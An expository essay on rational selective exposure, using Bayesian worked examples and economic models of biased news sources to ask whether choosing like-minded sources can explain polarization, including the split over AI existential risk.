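# Rational selective exposure: how choosing like-minded sources can drive opinions apart, and whether it explains the split over AI risk

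## What has to be explained, and the ideas needed to explain it

Selective exposure means choosing sources according to whether they lean toward what one already believes. Since the 1980s, economists and political scientists have built models in which people do this to make good decisions, rather than for comfort, as critics usually say. A reader has limited time, and a source that shares her starting view is sometimes the best use of it. If two groups start with different views and each chooses sources this way, they collect different evidence and can end up further apart than they began, even though nobody has reasoned badly.

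Choosing like-minded sources can drive opinions apart, but that does not show that it caused any particular split. Lasting splits are also puzzling, because in the standard economic models of learning, plentiful information brings opinions together. *Learning from Shared News* (Bowen, Dmitriev and Galperti, 2022) uses polling on global warming as one example. In 1997, 46% of Democrats and 46% of Republicans in the United States thought its effects had already begun. By 2021, the figures were 82% and 29%, although the internet had made information far more plentiful over those years.

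### Updating, and why shared evidence should produce agreement

Those models are Bayesian. A person gives a claim some probability before she sees a piece of evidence, her prior, and another probability afterwards, her posterior. The step from one to the other depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. In terms of odds the rule is a single multiplication:

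posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a farmer thinks there is a 30% chance that her well is contaminated. A test comes back positive for 80% of contaminated wells and 20% of clean ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 4. Her prior odds of 3 to 7 become 12 to 7, or about 63%. A negative result has a likelihood ratio of one quarter and lowers her odds to 3 to 28, or about 10%. A neighbor who starts at 70% would go to about 90% after a positive result and 37% after a negative one. His estimate stays higher than hers, but both estimates move in the same direction, and five independent positive tests would put both above 99%.

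The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a much more general result of this sort in 1962. Parmigiani (2012) summarizes it in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*: "All rational (and not too opinionated) agents will agree given enough common data."

*Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, by Nielsen and Stewart, states the theorem for two people and assumes three things. Both people learn the same evidence, the evidence keeps accumulating until it settles every question they have probabilities about, and neither gives probability zero to something the other thinks possible. The last condition, called absolute continuity, doesn't depend on how far apart they are. Someone at 99% and someone at 1% satisfy it, but a person at exactly zero fails it against a person at one in a million. If all three conditions hold, each person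 gives probability 1, in advance, to their opinions merging.

Merging can be slow. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture with code, models two observers of a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. The skeptic initially gives heads a probability of 0.11, and the optimist gives it 0.89. After *n* flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by 7/(*n* + 9), which is 78 percentage points at the start, 24 points after 20 flips and about one point after 600. Their full distributions of belief about the coin converge more slowly. On a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap, the distance between them falls from 0.99 to only 0.23 after 600 flips. Some disagreements may therefore last only because there is little evidence.

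Selective exposure breaks the requirement that both sides learn the same evidence. The two camps may be open-minded and gather evidence for years, but they see different coin flips. Robert Aumann's work on agreement does not cover them either, because it deals with people who have private information but share a prior, and the camps also have different priors.

Bowen and colleagues point out that in the standard models, even a small amount of balanced, informative news is enough to lead people to the truth eventually, and most people get some. One-sided reading can therefore explain a lasting split only if something else is also going on. For instance, readers might stop reading before they have seen enough evidence, or misjudge the sources they rely on.

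### What evidence is worth

When a reader should stop reading depends on what she has to decide. The value of information is how much better she expects her decision to turn out with a piece of evidence than without it. Suppose a new well costs the farmer 40, and drinking from a contaminated well would be a loss of 100 in the same units. At a 30% chance of contamination, keeping the old well has an expected loss of 30, so without a test she keeps it. With the test, she drills after a positive result, because 40 is less than the 63 she would expect to lose by staying. After a negative result she stays, with an expected loss of about 10. Positive results come up 38% of the time, so her overall expected loss with the test is about 21.2, and the test is worth the difference, 8.8.

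If she had started at 5%, a positive result would have raised her estimate only to 17%, too low to justify drilling. She would keep the well whatever the test showed, so the test would be worth nothing.

It could not be worth less than nothing, so long as it was free. The British statistician I. J. Good published a short proof of this in 1967, which Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out along with its forerunners. (Frank Ramsey had an unpublished proof of an analogous result, and the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson printed a closely related argument in 1931.) Write *f*(*j*, *k*) for the expected payoff of act *j* over the cases in which the evidence turns out to be *k*, weighted by how probable those cases are. A person who looks first can choose the best act for each *k* separately. A person who does not look has to choose one act for all of them together.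 The comparison is then

Σₖ maxⱼ *f*(*j*, *k*) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ *f*(*j*, *k*)

and the left side cannot be the smaller, because someone who has looked is always free to do what she would have done anyway. The two sides are equal when a single act is best whatever turns up, which is the position of the farmer at 5%.

Good's theorem is about what a person can expect before a test, according to her own probabilities. A free test may still mislead her, because one in five contaminated wells passes it.

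Good's theorem assumes that information is free. If the test costs more than 8.8, the farmer should skip it. If she has one free evening and a shelf of reports on groundwater, the theorem does not help her choose among them, because it shows only that reading any one of them is at least as good as reading none. Anyone short of time has to decide where to look. *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (Che and Mierendorff, 2018) models this choice. A decision maker has one unit of attention to divide between two news sources at each moment, each moment of delay lowers her payoff, and she may stop and act whenever she likes.

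### What a biased source is

The two sources in Che and Mierendorff's model are biased in a narrower sense than the everyday one. A biased source sends one kind of report more often than the facts alone would warrant, though it need not lie. One of their sources sends the report favoring a given state of the world whenever that state is true, and sometimes when it is false. It sends the contrary report only when it has conclusive news that the state is false.

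An engineer at the local water company could be a source of this kind. She reports "no proof of contamination" for every clean well and for half of the contaminated ones, and she reports contamination only when a laboratory has confirmed it. A like-minded source usually reports what its reader thinks likely, and reports the opposite only on strong evidence. The engineer is such a source for the farmer, who thinks the well is probably clean. An opposing source would usually report what the farmer thinks unlikely.

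A reader who knows a source's lean corrects for it. "No proof" is half as likely from a contaminated well as from a clean one (a likelihood ratio of one half), so the farmer's belief that her well is contaminated falls from 30% to about 18%. If she had mistaken the report for a negative result on the neutral test, it would have fallen to 10%. A report of contamination would raise it to 100%. She expects "no proof" with probability 0.85 and contamination with probability 0.15, and the average of the two posteriors, weighted by these probabilities, is exactly 30%.

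This is true of any source whose habits the reader understands, however strongly it leans. If she expected a source to raise her probability on average, she would already have reason to raise it. Che and Mierendorff therefore note that a news source cannot systematically bias a Bayesian's belief. The lean does affect how her belief is likely to move. A like-minded source will probably strengthen her view slightly, but occasionally it will overturn it.

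In Bowen and colleagues' model, people receive news first-hand and share it with friends, but some share only the news that favors one side. A listener who understands this treats a partisan friend's silence as a sign that the friend may have had unwelcome news, and her beliefs are not systematically distorted. Listeners who underestimate how often their friends receive news read too little into silence. If the news is also of low enough quality, people with lopsided sets of friends can end up nearly certain of opposite conclusions, even when the underestimate is slight. This split comes from misjudging sources, but from outside it can look just like one among people who judge their sources correctly.

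### The split over AI risk, and four conditions

People who have thought about the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about how likely it is to cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. The concerned camp gives this a high probability, and the skeptical camp gives it a very low one. They may disagree because each camp has mostly read its own literature. We can check this because the organizers of forecasting tournaments have since shown members of both camps the same arguments. But nobody can run repeated trials of an event that will happen once or not at all, so the camps might stay far apart for a long time even if they shared all their evidence.

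Selective exposure, of the rational sort, is the cause of a split like this one if four things are true:

1. The camps consult different sources.
2. Each choice of source pays, given the chooser's prior and the decision she faces.
3. What they find moves them apart.
4. Sharing the evidence closes the part of the gap that selection opened.

Different reading is the easiest of these to observe, but it shows the least by itself. People read different things because of their jobs, their languages or their friends. If the choice of source does not benefit the reader, something else explains it, perhaps comfort or habit, even if the effect on belief is the same. Different reading also does not have to drive people apart. If the laboratory had found contamination, the farmer's like-minded engineer would have moved her from 30% to certainty, past her neighbor at 70%.

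Sharing needs more care, as the neighbor's case helps to show. Suppose he consults a clean-water campaigner whose lean is equal and opposite to the engineer's. The campaigner reports "signs of contamination" for every contaminated well and half of the clean ones, and calls a well clean only when there is proof. If the engineer reports no proof of contamination and the campaigner reports signs of it, the farmer's estimate of the chance of contamination falls to about 18% and the neighbor's rises to about 82%, widening the gap between them from 40 points to 65.

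The farmer and the neighbor then compare notes. If the engineer and the campaigner work independently, this pair of reports comes up half the time whether the well is contaminated or clean, so together the reports are no evidence either way. The farmer goes back to 30% and the neighbor to 70%. Comparing notes removes the 25 points that selection added to the gap and leaves the 40 points they started with. Disagreement that remains after people exchange evidence therefore doesn't refute selective exposure. The size of the reduction matters, provided that people share the evidence itself and not just their conclusions.

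The farmer and her neighbor also agree on what each report means. People often do not, and then sharing evidence can push their opinions further apart. Nielsen and Stewart give the example of two polling experts before an election with two parties and two candidates in each. One expert gives the first party a 5/12 chance of winning and the other gives it 7/12. Both then learn who has won the two primaries. One expert thinks the first party has nominated its weaker candidate against the other party's stronger one, so he lowers his probability to 1/3. The other thinks the same nominee is the strongest of the four candidates and goes up to 2/3. The news has doubled the gap between them, even though both accept it. Evidence drives two people apart in this way exactly when its likelihood ratio is below 1 for the person with the lower probability and above 1 for the person with the higher.

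Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, find that disagreement can survive any amount of shared evidence. Two people who watch the same endless series of signals will come to agree about how often each signal appears. But if they are even slightly unsure how the signals relate to the question, they may still disagree substantially and permanently about the answer. They think most real disagreement is like this, and give the example of an economist who believes that peer effects are small and so distrusts the data or the methods when a study finds large ones. They support this claim with examples rather than a count of disagreements, so "most" is open to doubt. But differing interpretation is a serious rival to selective exposure as an explanation of any long-lasting split, and the best way to distinguish them is to have people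 exchange evidence. This should narrow a gap that comes from reading different things, but there is no reason to expect it to narrow one that comes from interpreting the same things differently.

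## Which source is worth reading before a single decision

Selective exposure is rational only if a reader gains something by choosing a source that leans her way. In *The value of biased information* (1985), the political scientist Randall Calvert considered a decision maker who wants only to choose well and whose advisers are imperfect. He showed that under reasonable circumstances she should practice selective exposure. This result does not require assuming that biased advice is cheaper than other advice, or that she values it for its own sake.

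The argument assumes that she chooses among a few actions and that her advice is coarse, meaning that her adviser gives a recommendation without the evidence behind it. Advice that cannot change her action is then worth nothing to her, like the water test for the farmer at 5%. If she already means to keep the well, an adviser is useful only if his recommendation to drill would persuade her. It will persuade her if he nearly always says to keep the old well, but not if he tells everybody to drill.

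Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies this to foreign policy. An unexpected recommendation from a biased adviser alerts a leader to the dangers of a proposal in a way that a neutral adviser's cannot. For example, a leader learns a lot when the most hawkish adviser advises against a strike.

### Suen's threshold argument

*The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* (Suen, 2004) describes advisers by how much evidence they need before they recommend a change. A person who leans strongly toward one action needs strong evidence to give it up, so an adviser who recommends the alternative on slight evidence is of little use to her. Suen also argues that the resulting bias can last if getting information takes money or effort. *A Spatial Theory of News Consumption and Electoral Competition* (Chan and Suen, 2005) puts the argument into a form that allows exact calculation.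 Its decision makers are voters choosing between two policies, but the same calculation works for the farmer.

Suppose that contamination ranges from 0 to 1 and that she thinks every level equally likely. Drilling a new well gains her the level of contamination minus 0.7, and keeping the old one gains her nothing, so she should drill only if the level is above 0.7. Her advisers know the level, but each tells her only whether it is above his own threshold.

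1. Without advice she expects a level of 0.5. Drilling would lose her 0.2 on average, so she keeps the well.
2. If an adviser says the level is below his threshold, she keeps the well, as she would have done anyway. Only a recommendation to drill can help her.
3. An adviser with threshold *t* recommends drilling with probability 1 − *t*, and the average level in those cases is (1 + *t*)/2. She follows him only if this average is above 0.7, so his threshold has to be above 0.4.
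4. The value of his advice is the chance that he recommends drilling times her average gain when he does, which is (1 − *t*) × ((1 + *t*)/2 − 0.7). This equals 0.045 − (*t* − 0.7)²/2, so it is largest when his threshold is 0.7, the same as hers, and it falls with the square of the distance between them.

| Adviser's threshold | How often he recommends drilling | Average level when he does | Value to the farmer |
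|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 30% | 0.85 | 0.045 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 0.95 | 0.025 |

The adviser at 0.4 knows exactly how contaminated the well is, but his recommendation to drill only makes her indifferent between drilling and not drilling. The adviser at 0.9 leans further than she does and is very convincing when he recommends drilling. But he does not recommend it between 0.7 and 0.9, when she ought to drill, so his advice is worth no more to her than that of the adviser at 0.5. The argument therefore favors a source that leans about as much as the reader does, not the most extreme one available.

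Gentzkow, Shapiro and Stone (2014), in *Media Bias in the Marketplace*, call this motive "delegation". Someone who acts on a coarse report in effect hands the decision to its writer, so she wants a writer who would decide as she would if she had the evidence.

She also has no use for a second adviser. Suppose the only advisers available have thresholds of 0.6 and 0.9. The one at 0.6 is the better choice for her. If she consults both and they disagree, the level must be between 0.6 and 0.9. The average is then 0.75, so she drills, as the adviser at 0.6 recommended. Chan and Suen conclude that voters who want only to vote correctly, at the least cost, have no reason to read more than one newspaper.

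They also concede that they have not derived this reading habit from voters' self-interest, because a single vote almost never decides the outcome. Their argument fits a person choosing a well or a job for herself better than it fits the voters they had in mind.

### One reading, with numbers

The farmer was reluctant to drill because of what she stood to gain. A strong prior has the same effect. Che and Mierendorff show this with an example where a person can consult one source, once, and then earns 1 for acting correctly and −1 for acting wrongly. Suppose Reader A gives a hypothesis H a probability of 0.7 and has to act as if H were either true or false.

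If she reads nothing, she acts on H. She is right with probability 0.7 and wrong with probability 0.3, so her expected payoff is 0.40.

The like-minded source always reports H when H is true. When H is false, it reports against H 60% of the time and otherwise reports H. It therefore reports against H with probability 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. Such a report proves H false, so A switches and is right. With probability 0.82 it reports H, which raises her probability of H to 0.70/0.82, about 85%, and she acts on H as she had planned. She is right with probability 0.70 + 0.18 = 0.88, for a payoff of 0.88 − 0.12 = 0.76.

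The opposing source is the mirror image. It always reports against H when H is false. When H is true, it proves this 60% of the time and otherwise reports against H. It proves H with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and A then acts on H and is right. It reports against H with probability 0.58, made up of 0.28 where H is true and 0.30 where H is false. Her probability for H then falls to about 48%, so she acts as if H were false. She is right with probability 0.42 + 0.30 = 0.72, for a payoff of 0.44.

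The opposing source gains A 0.04 over reading nothing, and the like-minded one gains her 0.36, although both are equally likely to detect the truth in the cases where they can. The difference comes from what she does when the source finds nothing decisive. With the like-minded source she acts on H, which she already thought the better bet. With the opposing source she acts against H, which Che and Mierendorff call the wrong default. Acting against H makes her right in the 30% of cases where H is false, but wrong in the 28% where H is true and the source failed to prove it, so the gain and loss nearly cancel.

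If A's prior on H is above about 71%, a report against H from the opposing source would still leave her thinking H more likely than not. She would act on H whatever that source reported, so it would be worth nothing to her. The like-minded source has some value at any prior short of certainty. The difference in value between the two sources disappears as her prior approaches 50%.

A neutral source, right 80% of the time whether H is true or false, would give A 0.60. Its two accuracy rates add up to 160%, as do the like-minded source's (100% and 60%). *Primetime Spin* (Burke, 2008) studies sources with a similar trade-off, which can become more accurate when H is true only by becoming equally less accurate when H is false, and vice versa. A gains 0.7 for each point of accuracy moved to the cases where H is true and loses 0.3 for each point taken from the others, so she wants to move as many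 points as possible. So does a reader who thinks H is 51% likely. People in this model want only to decide correctly, but they behave as if they enjoyed hearing that they were right. Burke adds that even an undecided reader will prefer a biased source, because its reports are unlikely to conflict with each other.

The preference for extreme sources comes from Burke's assumption that total accuracy is fixed. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that Burke doesn't say what kind of reporting would produce this. In their model, a source has a threshold, and its total accuracy falls as the threshold moves away from the center, so the most extreme source gives the reader no information. Readers prefer some lean across these models, but not always as much lean as possible.

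The 0.76 is also what A expects given her own prior. Someone who gives H a probability of 0.3 would expect A to earn 0.44 from following the like-minded source and 0.76 from following the opposing one. Gentzkow and colleagues point out that readers who want different things can each be right to use a different source. But if readers have different priors about the same fact, at least some of them are making systematic mistakes, and giving each the source she prefers may leave readers worse off on average.

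### Where the result fails

A like-minded source is better for A because both sources report only part of what they find. Che and Mierendorff compare them with a fuller source, which reports proof of H, proof against H, or neither. A would earn 0.76 from it, the same as from the like-minded source. The like-minded source doesn't distinguish "proof of H" from "neither," but A loses nothing because she acts on H in both cases. The opposing source doesn't distinguish "proof against H" from "neither," which A needs to tell apart. If both sources reported everything they found, their leans would no longer matter to her.

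Economists use Blackwell's criterion to compare sources across all decisions. One report is more informative than another if adding noise to the first could produce the second, and then nobody does better with the second, whatever her decision. This criterion usually can't rank coarse reports that lean different ways. Gentzkow and colleagues give the example of a 2003 battle in the Iraqi city of Samarra. All three outlets they quote reported the claim that American forces had killed 54 people. In their opening paragraphs, only Fox News mentioned that eight Iraqis had been captured, only the *New York Times* mentioned Iraqi anger at America, and only Al Jazeera mentioned the civilian bodies at the hospital. Which of these details a reader most needs depends on her decision.

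This argument gives a reader no reason to want a source that misreports what it found. Gentzkow and colleagues show that false reporting leaves every reader who uses the news only to make a decision worse off, including those who lean the same way as the source.

Adding a third action can reverse the ranking. Suppose A can also play safe and earn 0.65 whether or not H is true. She will now act on H only if she is more than 82.5% sure of it, so without reading she plays safe. A report of H from the like-minded source makes her 85% sure, just enough to act on H, and her expected payoff is again 0.76. With the opposing source, she acts on H if the source proves it and otherwise plays safe, so her expected payoff is 0.42 + 0.58 × 0.65, or about 0.80. She now needs proof good enough to make her give up playing safe, and she is more likely to get it from the opposing source.

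Oliveros and Vardy (2015), in *Demand for Slant*, find a related effect among voters who can abstain. Voters who lean considerably toward a candidate want news less biased in that candidate's favor than those with a weaker lean do.

Many decisions offer more than two actions. A might be able to put any share of her time or money on H, and lose the square of the difference between that share and the truth (1 if H is true, 0 if it is false). Her best share then equals her probability for H, so the calculation is the same for a forecaster scored on squared error. The like-minded source still does better, reducing A's expected squared error from 0.210 to 0.102, while the opposing source reduces it to 0.145. But the like-minded source's advantage is much smaller than before, and the opposing source now has some value at every prior except certainty. At a prior of 90%, the opposing source was worthless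 for the choice between two actions, but here it reduces the expected error from 0.090 to 0.078.

| What A reads | Payoff, two actions | Payoff, with a safe option worth 0.65 | Expected squared error of her probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.210 |
| Like-minded source | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.102 |
| Opposing source | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.145 |
| Both sources | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.084 |

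Reading both sources gives A the same information as the fuller source.

So far the two sources have been equally good at detecting the truth. If A knows that the opposing source is better at it, she may do better with that one. To match a like-minded source that exposes H as false in 60% of the cases where it is false, the opposing source would have to prove H in about 83% of the cases where it is true. This large difference shows how much the lean matters when there are only two actions. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) considers advisers who may also mislead. A leader can consult an adviser who shares her politics but knows less, and another who knows more but is more biased. As the better-informed adviser becomes more biased, the leader may first drop the like-minded one to keep the other truthful, and replace the better-informed one only at a still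 greater bias.

### Choosing a project and publishing a probability

An AI researcher choosing her next project is in a position close to A's. Suppose she thinks it 70% likely that a proposed method for making AI systems safe will fail, and she has to decide whether to spend the next year on it or on something else. She can't split the year between them very well, and the choice is hers alone. If she has an hour to ask one colleague, she should ask one who also doubts the method. If he says "don't bother," she has lost little, and if he says it works, she should take that seriously.

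Her position differs from A's in two ways. She can often read the paper and its data herself, so she doesn't depend on a colleague's verdict or lean. She may also have a third option, such as staying on a project that is going well. In that case, an enthusiast for the method or a determined critic of it could be more useful than someone who shares her doubts, depending on which of them is more likely to produce proof. The argument for like-minded advice is strongest when she has little time, two options and only other people's recommendations to go on.

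A researcher who publishes her probability of an existential catastrophe from AI can give any number from 0 to 100%, rather than choosing between two actions, and other people will use that number for decisions she doesn't know about. If she can read only one source, a like-minded one is still the better choice, but wanting to be accurate gives her a reason to read an opposing one second. In the example, adding the opposing source to the like-minded one leaves A's payoff from a choice between two actions at 0.76, but it reduces the expected error of her probability from 0.102 to 0.084.

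This matters when the person choosing a project also publishes her beliefs. Suppose A reads the like-minded source to choose a project, hears H, and publishes her new belief of 85%. Had she also read the opposing source, she would have moved to 100% about half the time and back to 70% otherwise. She would have chosen the same project either way, so she had no reason to read it.

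## What repeated reading does to two camps

Reader A stopped after one like-minded report because she could read only once. Now suppose that she can read as often as she likes. She still gives H a probability of 0.7, and a second reader, B, gives it 0.3. The payoffs are still 1 for acting correctly and −1 for acting wrongly, but each reading reduces the reader's payoff by 0.1. Each reader consults like-minded sources, which again expose a wrong view 60% of the time, independently of earlier readings. Before each reading, A and B consider only whether the expected benefit of that one reading exceeds 0.1.

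Reading a like-minded source helps only if the reader is wrong and the source proves it. The reader then earns 1 instead of −1, so the expected gain is 2 × (probability of being wrong) × 0.6, where 0.6 is the chance that the source reveals the error.

1. A starts with a 0.30 chance of being wrong. A reading gains her 0.36, so she pays for it.
2. If the source reports H, her probability rises to 0.854. Another reading would gain 0.176, so she pays again.
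3. If the source reports H again, she reaches 0.936. A third reading would gain only 0.077, less than it costs, so she stops and acts on H.

B does the same in the other direction. He stops at 0.064 after two reports against H, unless one of his sources proves H first.

If H is true, A's sources never report against it, so she ends at 0.936. B's two sources both report against it with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In a large camp of readers like B, each with separate sources, 84% learn that H is true. The other 16% end at 0.064, further from the truth than they began.

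| If H is true | Before reading | B finds proof (84%) | B finds none (16%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's probability for H | 0.70 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| B's probability for H | 0.30 | 1 | 0.064 |
| Gap between them | 0.40 | 0.064 | 0.872 |

The average of B's camp rises from 0.30 to 0.85 and that of A's camp from 0.70 to 0.94, so the gap between them shrinks from 0.40 to 0.09. If H is false, both averages fall in the same way with the camps' roles swapped, and a minority of A's camp keeps believing H. Like-minded reading therefore moves both camps toward the truth on average, but it moves some people permanently away from it.

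The size of that minority limits how much of a split this process can explain. For B, the odds on H fall to 0.16 of their starting value if he finds nothing, and 0.16 is also the share of his camp who find nothing. The two numbers match because evidence that cuts the odds on a claim to 1/*k* of their old value is at most 1/*k* as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. So when the claim is true, at most one reader in *k* can meet such evidence. Going from 30% to 3% divides the odds by about 14. If the claim is true, evidence they understood can have led no more than about 7% of the people who started at 30% to 3%, whatever sources they chose and whenever they stopped.

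The limit works differently when members of a camp share their sources. If everyone in B's camp relies on the same two reports, there is an 84% chance that they all learn the truth and a 16% chance that they all stop at 0.064. Even a large camp can therefore go wrong together through bad luck.

### Why the minority stays wrong

In the example, as Suen argues more generally, the bias lasts because getting information takes effort, so B stops reading before his error is corrected. If reading took no effort, he would continue, and only 1% of his camp would still lack proof after five readings.

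Lowering the price reduces the number of people who stay wrong, but those who do are more certain. The figures below again assume that H is true and that readers look one reading ahead.

| Cost of a reading | Readings before B stops | Share of B's camp that never learns H | Their final probability for H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 40% | 0.146 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 16% | 0.064 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 6% | 0.027 |

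B's choice to stop reading is reasonable. He knows he has a 6.4% chance of being wrong, and that finding out is worth less to him than the price of reading more. He would start again if that price fell below 0.077, or if the stakes of his decision rose by about a third.

### What happens when they compare notes

Suppose neither A nor B found contrary evidence, so they stand at 0.936 and 0.064, and each now discloses everything he or she read. The two reports of H from A's sources have a combined likelihood ratio of 2.5 × 2.5 = 6.25, and the two reports against H from B's sources have a combined ratio of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. The product is exactly 1, so the reports cancel, as the engineer's and the campaigner's did, and A returns to 0.7 and B to 0.3.

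Selection therefore explains why the gap grew from 0.40 to 0.87, and the difference in priors explains the remaining 0.40. Common exposure, in which people who disagree all study the same evidence and arguments, tests whether a real gap shrinks in this way.

When one of the two does have proof, sharing it makes both certain and closes the gap. Across all pairs like A and B, reading alone reduces the average gap from 0.40 to 0.19, and sharing reduces it to 0.06. Most of these disagreements therefore end unnoticed. Someone looking for lasting disputes will mainly find the 16% of pairs in which neither has proof, where sharing evidence leaves the priors unchanged.

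The result also depends on both sides sharing everything they read. If A tells B what she read but he doesn't share his reports, he returns to 0.3 while she stays at 0.936, and the gap is still 0.64. If they exchange only their conclusions, B hears that A is at 0.936, but he can infer her evidence only if he knows that she started at 0.7. If he assumes that she was always that confident, he learns nothing. Selective sharing can do even more harm when listeners misjudge it, as in the model of Bowen and colleagues.

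### A reader who plans ahead

A and B considered one reading at a time, but a reader who plans the whole sequence may choose differently. At a cost of 0.1 per reading, A's two like-minded readings are worth 0.722 to her after costs. She could instead start with the opposing source and alternate between it and the like-minded one until one of them produces proof. This takes 2.6 readings on average and always leads to the right action, so it is worth 1 − 0.263 = 0.737. B could do the same from his side, and then neither would end up wrong.

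The difference is small, and a slightly higher cost of information reverses it. At a cost of 0.13, two like-minded readings are worth 0.667 and the best plan that starts with the opposing source is worth 0.662, so A and B behave as in the example even if they plan perfectly. Small differences in the cost of information can therefore determine whether two moderate readers drift apart.

### Che and Mierendorff's model

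In the 2019 version of their model, published in the *American Economic Review*, Che and Mierendorff work out the reader's best plan for every prior and every cost of reading. Time is continuous, and reading has a cost *c* per unit of time. The source that leans toward H can publish only proof that H is false, and the other can publish only proof that H is true. If a source has proof to find, a reader who gives it her full attention receives that proof at a random time, at rate λ. When λ is 1, she waits one unit of time on average.

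Most of the time nothing turns up, and this is weak evidence too. If the source that would have disproved H stays silent, H becomes a little more likely. Write *p* for her probability of H and *a* for the share of her attention that goes to the source leaning toward H. As long as no proof arrives, her belief changes at the rate

d*p*/d*t* = λ(2*a* − 1)*p*(1 − *p*)

Her belief *p* drifts upward if she gives all her attention to the source that leans toward H (*a* = 1), and downward if she gives it all to the other source. If she divides her attention equally, the two sources' silences cancel out and *p* does not move, just as the reports of A and B cancelled when they compared notes.

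The best plan is always one of three, and Che and Mierendorff prove that the reader never switches between them:

- *Act now.* She is sure enough already, and reading is not worth the cost.
- *Read like-minded.* She looks for proof against her view. While none arrives she grows more confident, and at a certain level of confidence she acts without proof.
- *Read opposing.* She looks for proof in favor of her view, which she will find in the source that leans against it. While none arrives she grows less confident. When she is undecided she divides her attention equally between the two sources, and she waits until one of them gives her proof.

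Reading like-minded sources, the second plan, takes a limited time but sometimes leads to the wrong conclusion. Reading opposing sources, the third plan, never does, but it may take a long time.

In their two-period example, a reader can consult a source at most twice, and each consultation lowers her payoff by 0.125. A source that could prove her wrong or right does so 85% of the time. If her prior on H is below 0.07 or above 0.93, she acts at once. From 0.07 to 0.27 and from 0.73 to 0.93, she reads the like-minded source once and then acts. Between 0.27 and 0.73, she starts with the opposing source.

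At 0.7, A falls in the last group. If the like-minded source did not contradict her, she would be 94% sure of H, and a further reading would not be worthwhile. She would be wrong 4.5% of the time, for a net value of 0.785. The opposing source proves H with probability 0.595. If it doesn't, her probability falls to 26%, and she consults the same source again, which is now the like-minded one because she doubts H. If it again fails to prove H, she acts against H. Overall, starting with the opposing source leaves her wrong 1.6% of the time and takes 1.4 readings on average, for a net value of 0.793. If she could read only once, she would have to act on the 26%.

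### Why cheap information sends moderates to the other side

The table below shows the plans calculated from the formulas in Che and Mierendorff's proof, with payoffs of 1 and −1, no discounting of the future and a news rate of 1. It covers priors of 0.5 and above, and the plans for lower priors are mirror images.

| Cost per unit of time | Reads opposing | Reads like-minded | Acts now |
|---|---|---|---|
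| 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.93 | 0.93 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 to 0.78 | 0.78 to 0.90 | above 0.90 |
| 0.5 | never | 0.50 to 0.75 | above 0.75 |
| 1 or more | never | never | always |

No one reads opposing sources once the cost per unit of time passes about 0.24. Suppose A is at 0.7. At a cost of 0.2, the like-minded source would save her about 0.69 units of time, worth 0.14, but she would act wrongly 7.8% of the time, lowering her payoff by 0.16. She therefore reads the opposing source. At a cost of 0.5, the like-minded source would save her 1.6 units of time, worth 0.81, while the extra mistakes would lower her payoff by 0.47, so she reads it, but only briefly.

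A strong prior has an effect like that of a high reading cost. At a cost of 0.2, a reader at 0.7 reads for 1.85 units of time on average and always ends up right, while a reader at 0.8 reads for only 0.76 and is wrong 9% of the time. The more confident reader stops sooner because she has less to learn and starts closer to the point at which she would stop. A larger penalty for mistakes has the opposite effect. As it grows, readers with stronger priors also choose opposing sources, and a scientist who would accept nothing short of proof would always choose them.

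At a low information cost of 0.2, the effect of reading on two camps depends on where they start. A and B both read the other side, drift toward 0.5 and eventually learn the truth, which Che and Mierendorff call an "anti-echo-chamber" effect. A pair who start at 0.85 and 0.15 read their own side and stop at 0.90 and 0.10 if no proof arrives. If H is true, 63% of the readers who start at 0.15 stop at 0.10.

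Selection adds only 10 points to the gap between these two, because they were nearly ready to stop reading when they began. It adds most when the cost parameter is just high enough to rule out reading opposing sources. At a cost of 0.24, readers who start at 0.55 and 0.45 can end at 0.88 and 0.12, although only one in six of those who start on the wrong side will end at that side's extreme. In this model, people who begin nearly in agreement end far apart only with a moderate cost and some bad luck. When people begin far apart, most of the final gap comes from their priors.

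Che and Mierendorff also show that the beliefs of everyone who starts with like-minded sources become more polarized over time. They measure polarization as the median belief among people above 0.5 minus the median among people below it, counting people who have changed their minds on their new side. In the simple example of A and B, if H is true, this gap widens from 0.40 to 0.87, although only 8% of the whole population is left below 0.5. Meanwhile, the gap between the averages of the two original camps shrinks to 0.09. A survey that asks people which side they are on now could therefore show the opposite trend from one that follows the same people over the years.

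Che and Mierendorff find that the pattern survives when several of the model's assumptions are relaxed. It holds if readers sometimes come across news they were not looking for, or if false proofs occur but are rare. If readers learn more from their first hour with a source than from their tenth, many will divide their attention, but confident readers still lean toward their own side, and more so as their confidence grows. Che and Mierendorff also expect readers to move toward like-minded sources as a deadline approaches, because choosing the last reading before a decision is like choosing when only one reading is possible. They cite Stroud's analysis of the 2004 American election survey, in which partisan reading increased as election day came closer. That fits the model, but the intensity of the campaign could also have caused the increase.

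The model depends more heavily on proof being available at all. An opposing reader waits until proof arrives, so she would wait for ever on a question that no source can settle. The model's reassuring result about moderates does not hold for such questions.

### Readers who also learn from each other

The 16% of B's camp who stay wrong could learn from the other members. If each of them compared notes with one other member who had read separate sources, only 2.6% of the camp would still lack proof. Talking within a camp can therefore correct errors, if members share what they find.

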